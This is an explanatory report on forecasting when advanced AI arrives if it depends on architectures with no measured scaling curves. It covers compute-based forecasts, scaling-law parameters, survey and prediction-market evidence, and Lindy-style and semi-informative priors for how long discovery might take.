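# Forecasting AI progress when candidate architectures have no measured scaling behaviour

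## What a timeline forecast needs and what a new architecture leaves blank

AI timeline forecasts estimate when AI will reach some milestone, but forecasters choose different milestones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) uses AI that could readily do practically every cognitive task as well as a human professional. Here, "advanced AI" means AI that reaches any such milestone.

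Many of the best-known forecasts are based on computing power. An architecture is the design of an AI model, which determines how information flows through it and how it learns. The dominant architecture is the transformer, introduced by Google researchers in 2017. The current approach to AI is to pretrain large transformer-based models on huge datasets and then train them further, partly by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that succeed). Researchers have trained transformers at many sizes and found that their errors fall along a smooth curve as computation grows, so forecasters can extend the curve. They have no such curve for a candidate architecture, a proposed alternative that might lead to advanced AI, if nobody has trained it at several sizes.

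### How a compute-based forecast works

The forecaster estimates how much training compute advanced AI would require, how fast the compute available to developers is growing, and how fast better algorithms are increasing what each unit of compute can achieve. The forecast date is when the available compute reaches the required amount. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP.

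Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 look back at the best-known forecast of this type, estimates that physical compute for the largest training runs grows about 3.6× a year and that algorithms become about 3.0× more efficient. Together, these increase effective compute roughly 10.7× a year. If advanced AI needs a million times more effective compute than today's largest run, or six orders of magnitude (factors of ten), developers would cover slightly more than one order of magnitude a year and get there in just under six years. With the growth in physical compute alone, they would need almost eleven.

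That calculation multiplies physical compute by the efficiency gained from better algorithms to get effective compute. A run of 10^24 FLOP with algorithms ten times as efficient as those of a reference year counts as 10^25 effective FLOP.

Davidson used the same logic, dividing a distance by a speed to estimate how long it would take to get from AI that can readily handle 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can handle all of them. His best guess for the distance was four orders of magnitude of effective compute, though he thought anything from one to eight was plausible. In a simple model of rising human investment, effective compute grew by half an order of magnitude a year, so the transition took eight years. In his fuller model, where AI takes over part of the research, it took about five years.

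Some of these inputs are uncertain even for the current approach. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives a widely used estimate that better algorithms double effective compute every 8.4 months, or about 2.7× a year, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months for the doubling time. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho of the research institute Epoch AI put software progress at around 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. His estimate includes better data and the training that follows pretraining. Across that interval, if physical compute still grows 3.6× a year, the wait in the six-order example ranges from under three years to seven.

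### The scaling law behind the curve

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its compute, size or data. The basic version for compute is

L(C) = E + A·C^(-α)

Here L is the model's error (for a language model, how badly it predicts the next piece of text) and C is training compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, fitted this formula to small modern transformers and got E = 1.9, A = 86.2 and α = 0.093.

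E is the error that scaling cannot remove. Many sentences can continue in more than one way, so even a perfect predictor would often miss. Any error above E is avoidable, and the other two numbers describe how it shrinks.

A sets the height of the curve. Literally, it is the avoidable error of a model trained with a single operation, which is meaningless in practice, so A is useful only together with the exponent. Small differences in A can mean large differences in compute. If two architectures share the exponent 0.093 and one has an A that is 10% lower, that one reaches any given error with about a third of the compute the other needs.

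The scaling exponent α determines how fast avoidable error falls as compute grows. If α is 0.093, ten times more compute removes about 19% of the avoidable error, and halving that error takes about 1,700 times more compute. Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM, the main language architecture before the transformer. At that value, halving the avoidable error takes about 31,000 times more compute.

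None of this yields a date until someone decides which level of error corresponds to advanced AI. Sarma and colleagues point out that it is unclear how measurable quantities such as error relate to general intelligence. Forecasters who extend the transformer's curve have to guess where on it the milestone lies, though the curve itself is well measured. For a candidate architecture, they don't have a measured curve either.

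The compute-equivalent gain compares two methods by how many times more compute the old one would need to match the new one's performance. If the old method needs 5×10^22 FLOP to match the new one at 10^22, the gain is 5. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) introduced the measure in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, for techniques that developers apply after pretraining, such as teaching a model to use a web browser. They warned that a gain of 5 on one test may not be as useful overall as five times more compute, and that the number depends on which family of models is the baseline.

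Gundlach and colleagues treated the gain from a new algorithm as a function of compute instead of a single number, which matters a great deal for a new architecture. Two scaling curves with the same floor and exponent but different values of A lie a fixed distance apart, so the gain is the same at every scale. If the exponents differ, the curves spread apart or cross and the gain changes with scale, so effective compute can no longer be calculated by multiplying physical compute by a constant. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, gives a stylised case in which a new algorithm might be worth 2× at 10^15 FLOP and 1,000× at 10^25.

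### What is blank for a candidate

Davidson's framework assumes that some amount of compute would have sufficed to train advanced AI with the algorithms of 2020, and that later progress only lowers that amount. He acknowledges that it leaves out new algorithmic paradigms and does not treat data as a separate input. A forecaster could try to represent a new architecture as a large compute-equivalent gain, but this works only if the current approach could achieve the same result with enough compute. If the current approach's error levels off above the target error, no amount of compute will reach the target, and the gain is undefined.

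The constant A seems the easiest part of the formula to estimate, since one training run gives one point on the curve, but that point is informative only if the run was a good one. Researchers needed years to learn how to train and scale transformers well, and Gundlach and colleagues think other architectures might take a similar effort. An early, badly tuned run makes a candidate look worse than it is, and small errors in A lead to large errors in the compute estimate.

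Estimating the exponent takes runs at several sizes, and small mistakes in it matter more the further one extrapolates. Suppose a candidate exactly matches the transformer at 10^18 FLOP, has the same error floor, and must reach the error that the fitted transformer curve gives at 10^26 FLOP. With the transformer's exponent of 0.093, it would also need 10^26 FLOP. With 0.106 it would need about 10^25, and with 0.080 about 2×10^27. The last two figures differ by nearly 200×, or four years of growth at 3.6× a year, and a handful of small runs could easily miss the difference in exponent that separates them. These figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not predictions, because the curve was fitted to runs of at most about 10^18 FLOP. Published exponents for transformers alone range from 0.092 to 0.154, depending on the data and on how researchers split text into tokens.

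In principle, the floor E depends on the data and not on the model. Gundlach and colleagues found values close to 1.9 for both transformers and LSTMs trained on the same text, so a candidate that predicts that text could use the same value. But many candidates don't predict text. If a model learns from video or from acting in the world, its error is a different quantity in different units, and neither the floor nor the rest of the transformer's curve applies to it.

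The data requirement doesn't even appear in the formula, because L(C) assumes that the developer has split the compute well between a bigger model and more data. A fuller version, which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022 for a model called Chinchilla, makes the split visible:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) it trains on, and training compute is roughly 6·N·D. The usual rule of thumb from that work is 20 tokens per parameter, so a budget of 10^24 FLOP should train a model with about 90 billion parameters on 1.8 trillion tokens. A formula from 2020 had recommended too little data, and correcting it took two years even though researchers were studying transformers intensively. A candidate architecture starts with no such rule. It might need far less data than a transformer,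 or a kind of data that nobody has collected.

Finally, a forecaster needs to know whether the curve will continue. Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty (2025) reviewed more than 50 studies in *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* and concluded that scaling laws do not always generalise across architectures and training strategies. Transformers for images follow a power law and then level off at extreme compute. Some models get worse before they get better as scale rises. Models that route each input to specialised parts can show diminishing returns at large sizes. A fitted exponent describes the range of scales over which it was measured, and a candidate architecture has been measured over a short range or not at all.

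### Three degrees of ignorance

How much of this is blank depends on how far the candidate has come, and the forecaster's effort should go to different places accordingly.

Sometimes the algorithm is undiscovered. The standard example is brain-like AI, which would learn by the same principles as the human brain. People can argue that such an algorithm exists, since brains run one, but nobody can write it down. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) expects a paradigm after today's language models that would not rely on training data for its capabilities and would need very little compute to get from a blank start to human-level AI. If he is right, the hardware already exists and growth in compute hardly affects the forecast. The forecast then depends on the discovery wait (the time until someone finds the missing idea and first shows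 that it works) and the development lag from that demonstration to a full-scale system. Forecasters who doubt him still need a compute estimate, but for an undiscovered algorithm the discovery wait matters most, because no other step can start until it ends.

Other candidates exist on paper, but nobody has scaled them. In 2022 Yann LeCun published a design for a complete system that would learn a model of the world by observation and use it to plan. The proposal included no training runs of the whole system at several sizes. A written design removes much of the wait for discovery, though the idea may still not work. A forecaster can also use the design to count the operations in a training step, and so work out the price of a run of any given size, but not to predict how good the resulting model would be. The most important steps here are estimating compute and data requirements without a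 scaling curve. Forecasters usually do this from an anchor, a known quantity such as the brain's computation that stands in for the unknown one.

The remaining case is a candidate that researchers have measured only at small sizes. Joint-embedding world models, the central component of LeCun's design, were in this position until recently. They learn to predict an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every pixel or word. For such a candidate, the forecaster has provisional values for A and α over a narrow range, and the most important step is to interpret those first experiments well. A test at one size would be enough if the gain over the old method were the same at every size, but, as Forethought notes, the forecaster would have to know that beforehand. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of algorithms that do worse than the incumbent in small tests but would overtake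 it at scale. Small-scale results, whether disappointing or promising, are therefore weaker evidence than they seem.

### What a candidate is up against in late 2026

Training compute for the current approach keeps growing. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, puts the growth for leading language models at 5× a year since 2020, about 10,000× in total. (The 3.6× in the worked example is lower because it combines past growth with projections of what companies plan to do.) The largest training run publicly known in mid-2026, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI, and developers may have passed it since. That is more than 100 million times the compute used in the small transformer experiments behind this section's formula.

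Capability gains have also sped up. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (trained to work through a problem before answering) appeared. Models without that training gained 6 points a year. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166 points, two ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

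The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter rises about 2.5× a year, and a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. Training runs that grow 5× a year have to last longer or take a rising share of the available chips, and neither can go on indefinitely. In Davidson's simple model, growth in effective compute drops from 0.7 to 0.4 orders of magnitude a year once the largest run's share of chips can no longer rise. A candidate architecture that could use the existing chips would be able to scale up much faster than transformers did.

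## Deciding how much of the forecast depends on an unmeasured architecture

Most people are uncertain whether the current approach will reach the milestone without a new architecture, so the first number to choose is the probability that it will. The higher this probability, the more the forecast can rely on extending the transformer's curve, and the less the candidate architectures matter. The remaining probability is divided among routes with no measured scaling behaviour. Each route's share is its mixture weight.

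People choose very different numbers here. Some of the disagreement is about AI, and some of it comes from what they mean by "new".

### What counts as new

Today's best models already differ in many details from the 2017 transformer, so the current approach has already been replaced if every change counts as a new architecture. But the current approach can hardly fail if it includes any neural network trained on text.

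Hybrid models, which combine attention layers with recurrent layers, are the hard case. An attention layer, the core of a transformer, compares each token with every earlier token and takes a weighted average of their contents. A recurrent layer keeps a running summary of fixed size and updates it at each token, which takes less computation on long texts. Jamba, a hybrid from AI21 Labs, has one attention layer for every seven state-space layers, which are a type of recurrent layer.

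People who run prediction markets have had to define what counts as a transformer. *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, on the play-money site Manifold, counts a model as one if attention layers do most of the mixing of information between tokens. Jamba would probably fail that test, while a hybrid with the proportions reversed would pass. In another Manifold market, *Will we still use (slight modifications of) transformer-based LLMs we currently use*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini proposed a looser standard, which is whether someone would recognise the core idea of the best model as an improved Llama, Meta's open transformer. He would count state-space models as new, but would use his own judgement for a mixture of the two.

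The mathematics makes the line look thinner still. Linear attention, a cheaper variant of attention, computes the output at token t as

o_t = Σ (q_t · k_i) v_i, summed over every token i up to t

The vectors k_i and v_i come from token i, and q_t comes from the current token. Since q_t is the same in every term, the model doesn't have to revisit the earlier tokens. It can keep a running total instead:

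S_t = S_(t-1) + k_t v_tᵀ, with o_t = S_tᵀ q_t

Linear attention is a recurrent layer. A common kind of state-space layer differs only in that it multiplies the previous state, S_(t-1), by a number a_t, usually below 1, so that old information fades. If a_t is always 1, the two layers are identical. Yet the Manifold rule counts linear attention as a transformer and state-space models as something else.

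*From AGI to ASI* (2026) counts a change as an evolution of the current paradigm if a large research community is already working on it with frontier-scale models. The authors expect human-level AI to need some of these changes.

For a timeline forecast, a more useful test is whether anyone has measured the relevant scaling curve. A hybrid that developers have trained at many sizes belongs with the current approach, however a market would classify it. Its gains are already part of the yearly improvement in algorithms, so a forecaster who moves it to the "new architecture" route without lowering that rate of improvement counts those gains twice. A model built entirely from attention layers that kept learning from experience for years might belong with the unmeasured candidates, because the existing curves describe models that stop learning when training ends.

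### Whether the current approach will suffice

People who expect current architectures to suffice argue mainly from past progress. As Sarma and colleagues summarise the argument, there is no principled reason for the trends to fail at any particular scale, and incremental improvements will supply whatever else is needed. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in spring 2026 that he was "basically 70 to 80% there" on AGI and expected it within a couple of years, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. In the same article, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replies that scaling laws are empirical observations, like Moore's law, and that the scaling trend has begun to fade.

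The second half of Marcus's reply fits the evidence of late 2026 badly, because scores on Epoch AI's index have risen faster since reasoning models appeared. The first half is right, but it gives no date for the trend to end. In *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, the AI news site Transformer found little hard evidence that scaling would stop working soon.

Both sides expect benchmark scores to keep rising, so Sarma and colleagues think the crux is whether the gains carry over to novel tasks. Evidence from mathematics favours the current approach, since researchers used AI in November 2026 to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Evidence from AI research is more mixed. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6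 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Newer models did better, but they already knew of the method.

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes expects that large language models will never become superintelligent, however much data, reinforcement learning or surrounding software developers add. By his demanding standard, a general intelligence should be able to write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. Humans can do this, so some algorithm can. Byrnes thinks the human cortex is more or less one uniform learning algorithm that starts out random. The brain's design has to fit in a small genome and changed little after humans split from chimpanzees, yet humans went on to invent farming, science and computers. He infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack,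 and that developers compensate for this with huge amounts of compute and engineering.

The brain is good evidence that another very capable learning algorithm exists, but much weaker evidence that language models can't reach the same milestone by a clumsier method. Byrnes states in the essay that they can't, but doesn't argue for it there and says he could be wrong.

Byrnes argues that such an algorithm could exist even though nobody has found it yet. He concedes that very profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come years earlier, but he lists some exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, which had a $1 million prize and no proof when he wrote. The later proof is consistent with his argument, because it took 167 years to find. But it counts against his prediction that language models would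 help find the next paradigm only in the way that software libraries and search engines help, because a system that contributes to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a different sort of tool.

The choice of milestone greatly affects how much of the forecast depends on an unmeasured architecture. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that AGI had already arrived, meaning an agent that makes a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. R&D World reports that he also put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. By his account, the current approach has passed his milestone but is still far from one like Byrnes's.

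Yann LeCun objects to what language models learn. "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs," he said before leaving Meta, as Transformer reports. *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025) quotes his diagnosis that today's systems "are all forms of System 1", meaning fast, automatic thinking. He proposes the world model at the centre of his 2022 design as the remedy. A 2025 panel report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) gives a supporting reason in its chapter on robots and other embodied systems. Text leaves out the everyday knowledge that writers assume their readers share, and a system that only watches video doesn't learn how to act. An agent that can intervene in the world can test its beliefs about cause and effect.

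Reasoning models have weakened the System 1 charge, since they work through a problem before answering. The rest of the argument applies directly to milestones that require physical work, but much less to those that involve writing software or proofs. A world model also may not require a new architecture, since *From AGI to ASI* lists robust internal world models among the things the current paradigm might acquire or develop by itself.

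Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project takes an intermediate position in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). He is unimpressed by most claims about the limits of the current approach, because one supposed limit after another has fallen in the last ten years. The two he finds plausible are that today's models don't keep learning on the job as people do (continual learning) and that they need far more data than people to learn the same thing (data efficiency). He wouldn't be surprised if models had so far come only a small fraction of the way to human level on either.

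He doubts that either limit would stop AI from automating AI research. A company can learn from all its deployed agents at once, which might make up for slow learning from each example. It can also give agents very large file systems to consult, update their parameters regularly, and quickly build new training environments for whatever they lack. He expects the missing paradigm shifts to follow soon after AI has greatly sped up research.

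Evidence from late 2026 supports at least the start of this story. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR, an independent evaluator with access to internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks AI's help with the research is probably the main cause. People were still in charge of the research, which was well short of fully automated. As Kokotajlo's argument would predict, the acceleration came without anyone announcing human-level continual learning.

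His view also shows that the yes-or-no question is flawed, because AI systems built with the current approach could fall short of advanced AI and still be good enough to find a replacement for that approach.

Some people who built today's models are looking for a replacement architecture. Jerry Tworek was one of OpenAI's firmest believers in reinforcement learning. He now thinks it has not led to AGI, and he is working on a next-generation architecture, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said he would bet on another architecture that improves on transformers as much as they improved on LSTMs. Gary Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, takes this as an admission that AGI requires one. In the words quoted, Altman expects a large gain but doesn't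 say AGI depends on it, and such a gain may only save time. If effective compute grows about tenfold a year, an architecture that is ten times as efficient brings a compute-limited date forward by roughly one year.

### What the surveys asked

The most-cited survey result on this dispute comes from the same AAAI report, published in March 2025, in which 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The survey had 475 respondents, about 20% of them students. Academia was the main affiliation for 67% and a corporate research environment for 19%, and just over half were in North America. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on. About 55% took the questions on reasoning and 31% those on embodied AI, so the 76% may be a share of well under 475 people.

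The question's wording is a poor match for a mixture weight. It doesn't mention architecture, so a researcher who expected transformers to succeed with better training methods could reasonably have answered "unlikely". It also sets no date. The sample seems to have leaned towards other methods too. Of those who answered the reasoning questions, 61.8% thought human-level reasoning would require at least half of the techniques to be symbolic, meaning explicit rules and logic.

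The 76% is also a share of respondents, so it can't be used as a probability. The same survey result is compatible with very different average estimates. If everyone who answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely" meant a 20% chance of success and everyone else meant 70%, the average would be 32%. If they meant 5% and 50%, it would be about 16%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a more recent survey, run from 20 April to 11 May, on when AGI will arrive. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists.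 If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an excellent record) in 2047.

The institute also asked what would enable or block AGI by 2040, but its published highlights don't give a probability that a new architecture will be necessary, and we can't infer one from the dates the experts gave. An expert might answer 2050 because they expect language models to stall, because they expect them to improve slowly, or because the definition of AGI is strict. The panel has also been too cautious about the current approach. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR estimated that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours.

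### The Frankle–Rush wager

Two machine-learning researchers, Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, made a bet that is easier to settle. Frankle bet that on 1 January 2027 "a Transformer-like model will continue to hold the state-of-the-art position" on "most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing", and Rush bet against it.

The term "transformer-like" raises the problem of definition again. A trader on Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a market that tracks the wager, asked whether mixture-of-experts models count. These models send each token to a few specialised parts of the network. Another trader relayed Rush's answer that they do, as long as the experts are transformers. Someone else asked about hybrids such as Jamba and got no ruling from either bettor.

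The odds have moved in Frankle's favour. The Manifold market rose from 56% in August 2025 to 64% in April 2026. Metaculus forecasters were much more confident. Their question, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art...* (2024), covers the same date in nearly the same terms, and its forecast rose from 72% in October 2024 to 90% in February 2025, 92% in August and 98% in November. Both crowds are small, with 19 forecasters on Metaculus and 129 traders on Manifold. Manifold traders use play money, so they have little reason to tie up their balance for a year to correct a price, and doubts about hybrids may account for more of the gap. The wager is still open with less than a month to go, and Metaculus plans to resolve its question on 2 January 2027.

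Some of the rise on Metaculus comes from time passing. If the chance of a rival overtaking the transformer were constant, 72% with 2.2 years left would imply a risk of about 14% a year. At the same risk, the forecast with 1.1 years left would be about 85%. The actual forecast of 98% implies a risk below 2% a year, so forecasters had also become much more sceptical that a challenger was close.

None of this shows that transformers will be enough to reach advanced AI. A transformer could lead every language benchmark on January 1, 2027, and its successors could still fall short of advanced AI in 2032. Or a state-space model could take the lead because it needs less compute on long documents, even though transformers would have reached the milestone a year later. The market on the first AGI addresses the question more directly, and its odds are far lower. Its price fell from 51% to 44% in February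 2026, a few months after Metaculus forecasters gave the transformer a 98% chance of keeping its lead.

Even that market does not distinguish being first from being sufficient. A separate Manifold market on sufficiency resolves to "no" if credible evidence shows that innovations beyond transformers "were essential to achieving AGI". That is the right question for a mixture weight, but it will be hard to judge because, once one route has succeeded, nobody may bother to find out whether the other would have.

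### Setting the weight

After choosing the milestone and defining "new", a forecaster can estimate how much weight to give an unmeasured architecture by answering three questions. How likely is the current approach to reach the milestone eventually? If it would, how likely is a new architecture to get there sooner? If it wouldn't, how likely is the current approach to automate the research that finds a new architecture? For illustration, suppose the answers are 70%, 10% and 60%.

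| Route to advanced AI | Calculation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The current approach gets there first | 0.70 × 0.90 | 63% |
| A new architecture overtakes a current approach that would have sufficed | 0.70 × 0.10 | 7% |
| The current approach falls short, but AI built on it finds the new architecture | 0.30 × 0.60 | 18% |
| The current approach falls short, and people find the new architecture | 0.30 × 0.40 | 12% |

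Here 37% of the forecast depends on an architecture with no measured scaling curve. Byrnes would put nearly all the weight in the last row, while Kokotajlo's arguments favour the first and third rows. The weights should change with the milestone. The same forecaster might give the current approach 95% for automating software engineering and 50% for doing everything a person can do, including physical work.

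Forecasters can easily give unmeasured routes no weight by accident. Byrnes complains that many AI safety researchers agree, when asked directly, that important changes in AI algorithms are possible, but answer every other question as if they expected none. *From AGI to ASI* concentrates on evolutions of the current paradigm because true shifts are nearly impossible to predict. That is a sensible limit for a research survey, but a forecast that leaves out a route gives it a probability of zero. As a remedy, Kokotajlo considers giving new paradigms a percentage chance each year of changing the slope of the capability trend.

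The opposite mistake is to add several decades to a forecast merely because one doubts that language models will lead to AGI. If AI built on the current approach finds the replacement, the wait could be short. It could also be short if people find it, provided Byrnes is right that the new paradigm will need little compute and little further research. In 2025, he guessed that AGI was probably 5 to 25 years away, or between 2030 and 2050. Assuming AGI comes this century, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects it at the end of that range.

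## Estimating when the idea arrives and how long it takes to scale up

Forecasters need a date for every route that depends on a new architecture, which they can get by adding the wait for its discovery to the development lag. It helps to estimate the two separately because they depend on different things. More researchers might shorten the wait, for instance, while more chips would mainly shorten the lag.

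### The Lindy rule

Lindy's law holds that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on. Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) applies this to the time since the last big advance in AI. Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists the landmarks on the way to today's language models: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (an early layered network) in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and chain-of-thought reasoning in 2024. Anyone who thinks language models are a dead end has to decide how far back on this list the field went wrong. In Alexander's reading, LeCun would keep deep learning and replace the transformer, while Marcus would combine deep learning with something else.

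Suppose the last advance of the required size came s years ago. The present lies somewhere in the gap between that advance and the next one. If every point in the gap is equally likely, the chance that the next advance comes within t years is

P(wait ≤ t) = t/(s + t)

When s years of the gap have already passed, the remaining wait is at most t years only if those s years make up at least s/(s + t) of the whole gap. The median wait is s years, the 25th percentile is s/3, and the 75th percentile is 3s.

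| Last advance of the required size | Years ago (s) | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought reasoning, 2024 | 2 | 0.7 years | 2 years | 6 years |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5.3 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron, 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

Alexander gives the medians and 25th percentiles for the transformer and deep learning. He concludes that even someone who thinks AGI needs another advance that big should put a 25% chance on it arriving within three to five years. He doesn't discuss the right-hand column, which follows from the same formula. A forecaster who accepts a 25% chance of an advance as big as the transformer by 2029 must, under that formula, also accept a 25% chance that it won't come before 2053. Alexander calls the rule a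 useful upper bound because he expects progress to be faster than it implies, but the formula puts no upper limit on the wait, and the average wait it implies is infinite.

The choice of reference class affects the estimate more than anything else. Moving one row down the table can nearly double or nearly quadruple the wait, and people choose the landmarks with hindsight. The next advance as big as the transformer may also not be the one AGI needs. If AGI needs two such advances, one building on the other, the median wait is longer than nine years.

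The rule also does badly just after an advance. In 2018, when the transformer was a year old, the rule would have implied even odds of a comparable advance by 2019 and an 89% chance by 2026. Alexander's own list includes nothing of that size since. The test is slightly unfair because it picks the worst moment to apply the rule, but it shows an assumption that a more careful method can replace.

### Semi-informative priors

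Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asks what someone should believe about AGI if they had gone into isolation in 1956, when the field began, and had since learned only how much effort went into AI research each year and that this research had not yet produced AGI. By AGI he means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money.

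Davidson starts from Laplace's rule of succession. Treat each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and suppose that before the first trial every value of that chance is equally likely. After N failures, the probability of success on the next trial is 1/(N + 2). There had been 64 failures by the end of 2020, so the chance for 2021 was 1/66. The chance of failing in all of the next 16 years was

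65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 80%

That leaves a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. The general formula is t/(N + 1 + t), which is the Lindy rule with s = N + 1. Most of the difference between Alexander's figures and this one comes from using 1956 instead of 2017 as the starting year.

Davidson rejects the 20%, because Laplace's rule implies that the field's founders should have expected a 50% chance of AGI in their first year. Over ten years it would have been 91%, as Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) points out. He therefore lets the forecaster choose the first-trial probability, the chance of success in the first year. If this is 1/X, then with his usual settings the chance after N failures is 1/(X + N), and

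P(success within t years) = t/(X + N − 1 + t)

A low first-trial probability of 1/X has the same effect as adding about X years of failure to the record. Another setting, the number of virtual successes, determines how quickly failures reduce the estimate. In Epoch AI's example, the yearly chance starts at 1/100 and 100 failures follow. With one virtual success the chance falls to 1/200, but with ten it falls only to 1/110. Davidson mostly uses one virtual success.

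He chooses the first-trial probability by comparing AGI with other ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, and with technologies that transformed work and society. He favours a value between 1/1000 and 1/100. At 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/379, or about 4%.

A trial can be a year, a 1% increase in the total researcher-years devoted to AI so far, or a 1% increase in the compute used for the largest training run. Researcher-years and compute were both growing fast, so using either would give many more trials before 2036 than counting by year.

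| One trial is | Low first-trial probability | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson's overall answer is 8%, and other plausible inputs give answers from 1% to 18%. To get 8%, he puts 30% weight on each kind of trial and 10% on AGI being impossible. He also puts 85% weight on a start in 1956 and 15% on a start in 2000. He chose all these weights by intuition.

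Davidson's method ignores almost everything people know about AI. Between the end of 2020 and the end of 2026, AI went from GPT-3 to proving the Riemann hypothesis, while the calendar version's yearly chance of AGI fell from 1/364 to 1/370. Davidson meant the result as a starting point, to be updated with other evidence. It is most useful against people who are sure that AGI is far off because it hasn't happened yet. Sixty or so years of failure barely change the odds if X is 300, so anyone who put the chance of AGI by 2036 well below 5% must have thought from the start that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

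The 8% is the probability of AGI itself, so it already includes the development lag, and adding a lag would count it twice. To estimate the wait for the discovery, the forecaster has to count the discovery as the success instead of AGI. Suppose someone in 2017 would have given a 1 in 10 chance of a successor to the transformer within a year. Then X is 10, nine yearly trials have failed, and the median wait from today is 18 years, twice what the Lindy rule gives.

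### Counting insights

The Median Group's interactive timelines model counts insights instead of years. An insight here is a fundamental advance in understanding that lets AI do more without using more resources, which separates the effect of new ideas from that of growing compute. The model assumes that insights accumulate at a constant rate. The forecaster then has to estimate what share of the necessary insights researchers have already found.

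If people found the existing insights at a steady pace over 70 years, and these are 80% of the insights AGI needs, the rest will take another 17.5 years. At 95% the wait is under four years, and at 10% it is 630. Nobody knows the share, so the forecaster has to spread probability over the possible values, and the low ones give the model a very long tail. If the chance that AGI needs more than k times as many insights as people have found is 1/k, the result is the Lindy rule again, with s = 70.

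The count lets a forecaster update when someone makes a discovery, which Davidson's calendar cannot do. But it treats all insights as equal, though the transformer surely mattered more than most. It is also likely to miss recent insights, since researchers often recognise an idea's importance only years later. The steady pace is also hard to reconcile with the field's enormous growth. If the pace has been rising, extending the 70-year average makes the estimated wait too long.

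### Whether the pace of discovery will hold

The easiest ideas tend to come first, which would make the next one harder to find. Alexander replies that fields also gain researchers over time, and that the two effects usually cancel out, so the time between advances stays about the same.

Davidson measures trials in researcher-years. If a trial is a 1% increase in all the research done so far, doubling the total takes about 70 trials, whether that happens over four years or forty. Each trial takes more work than the last, so the number of trials per year stays constant, as Alexander expects, only while the total grows by a constant percentage each year. If growth slows, there are fewer trials per year. The relevant research is on new architectures, and it may not be growing as fast as the rest of AI. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has said that fundamental AI research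 is hard to fund.

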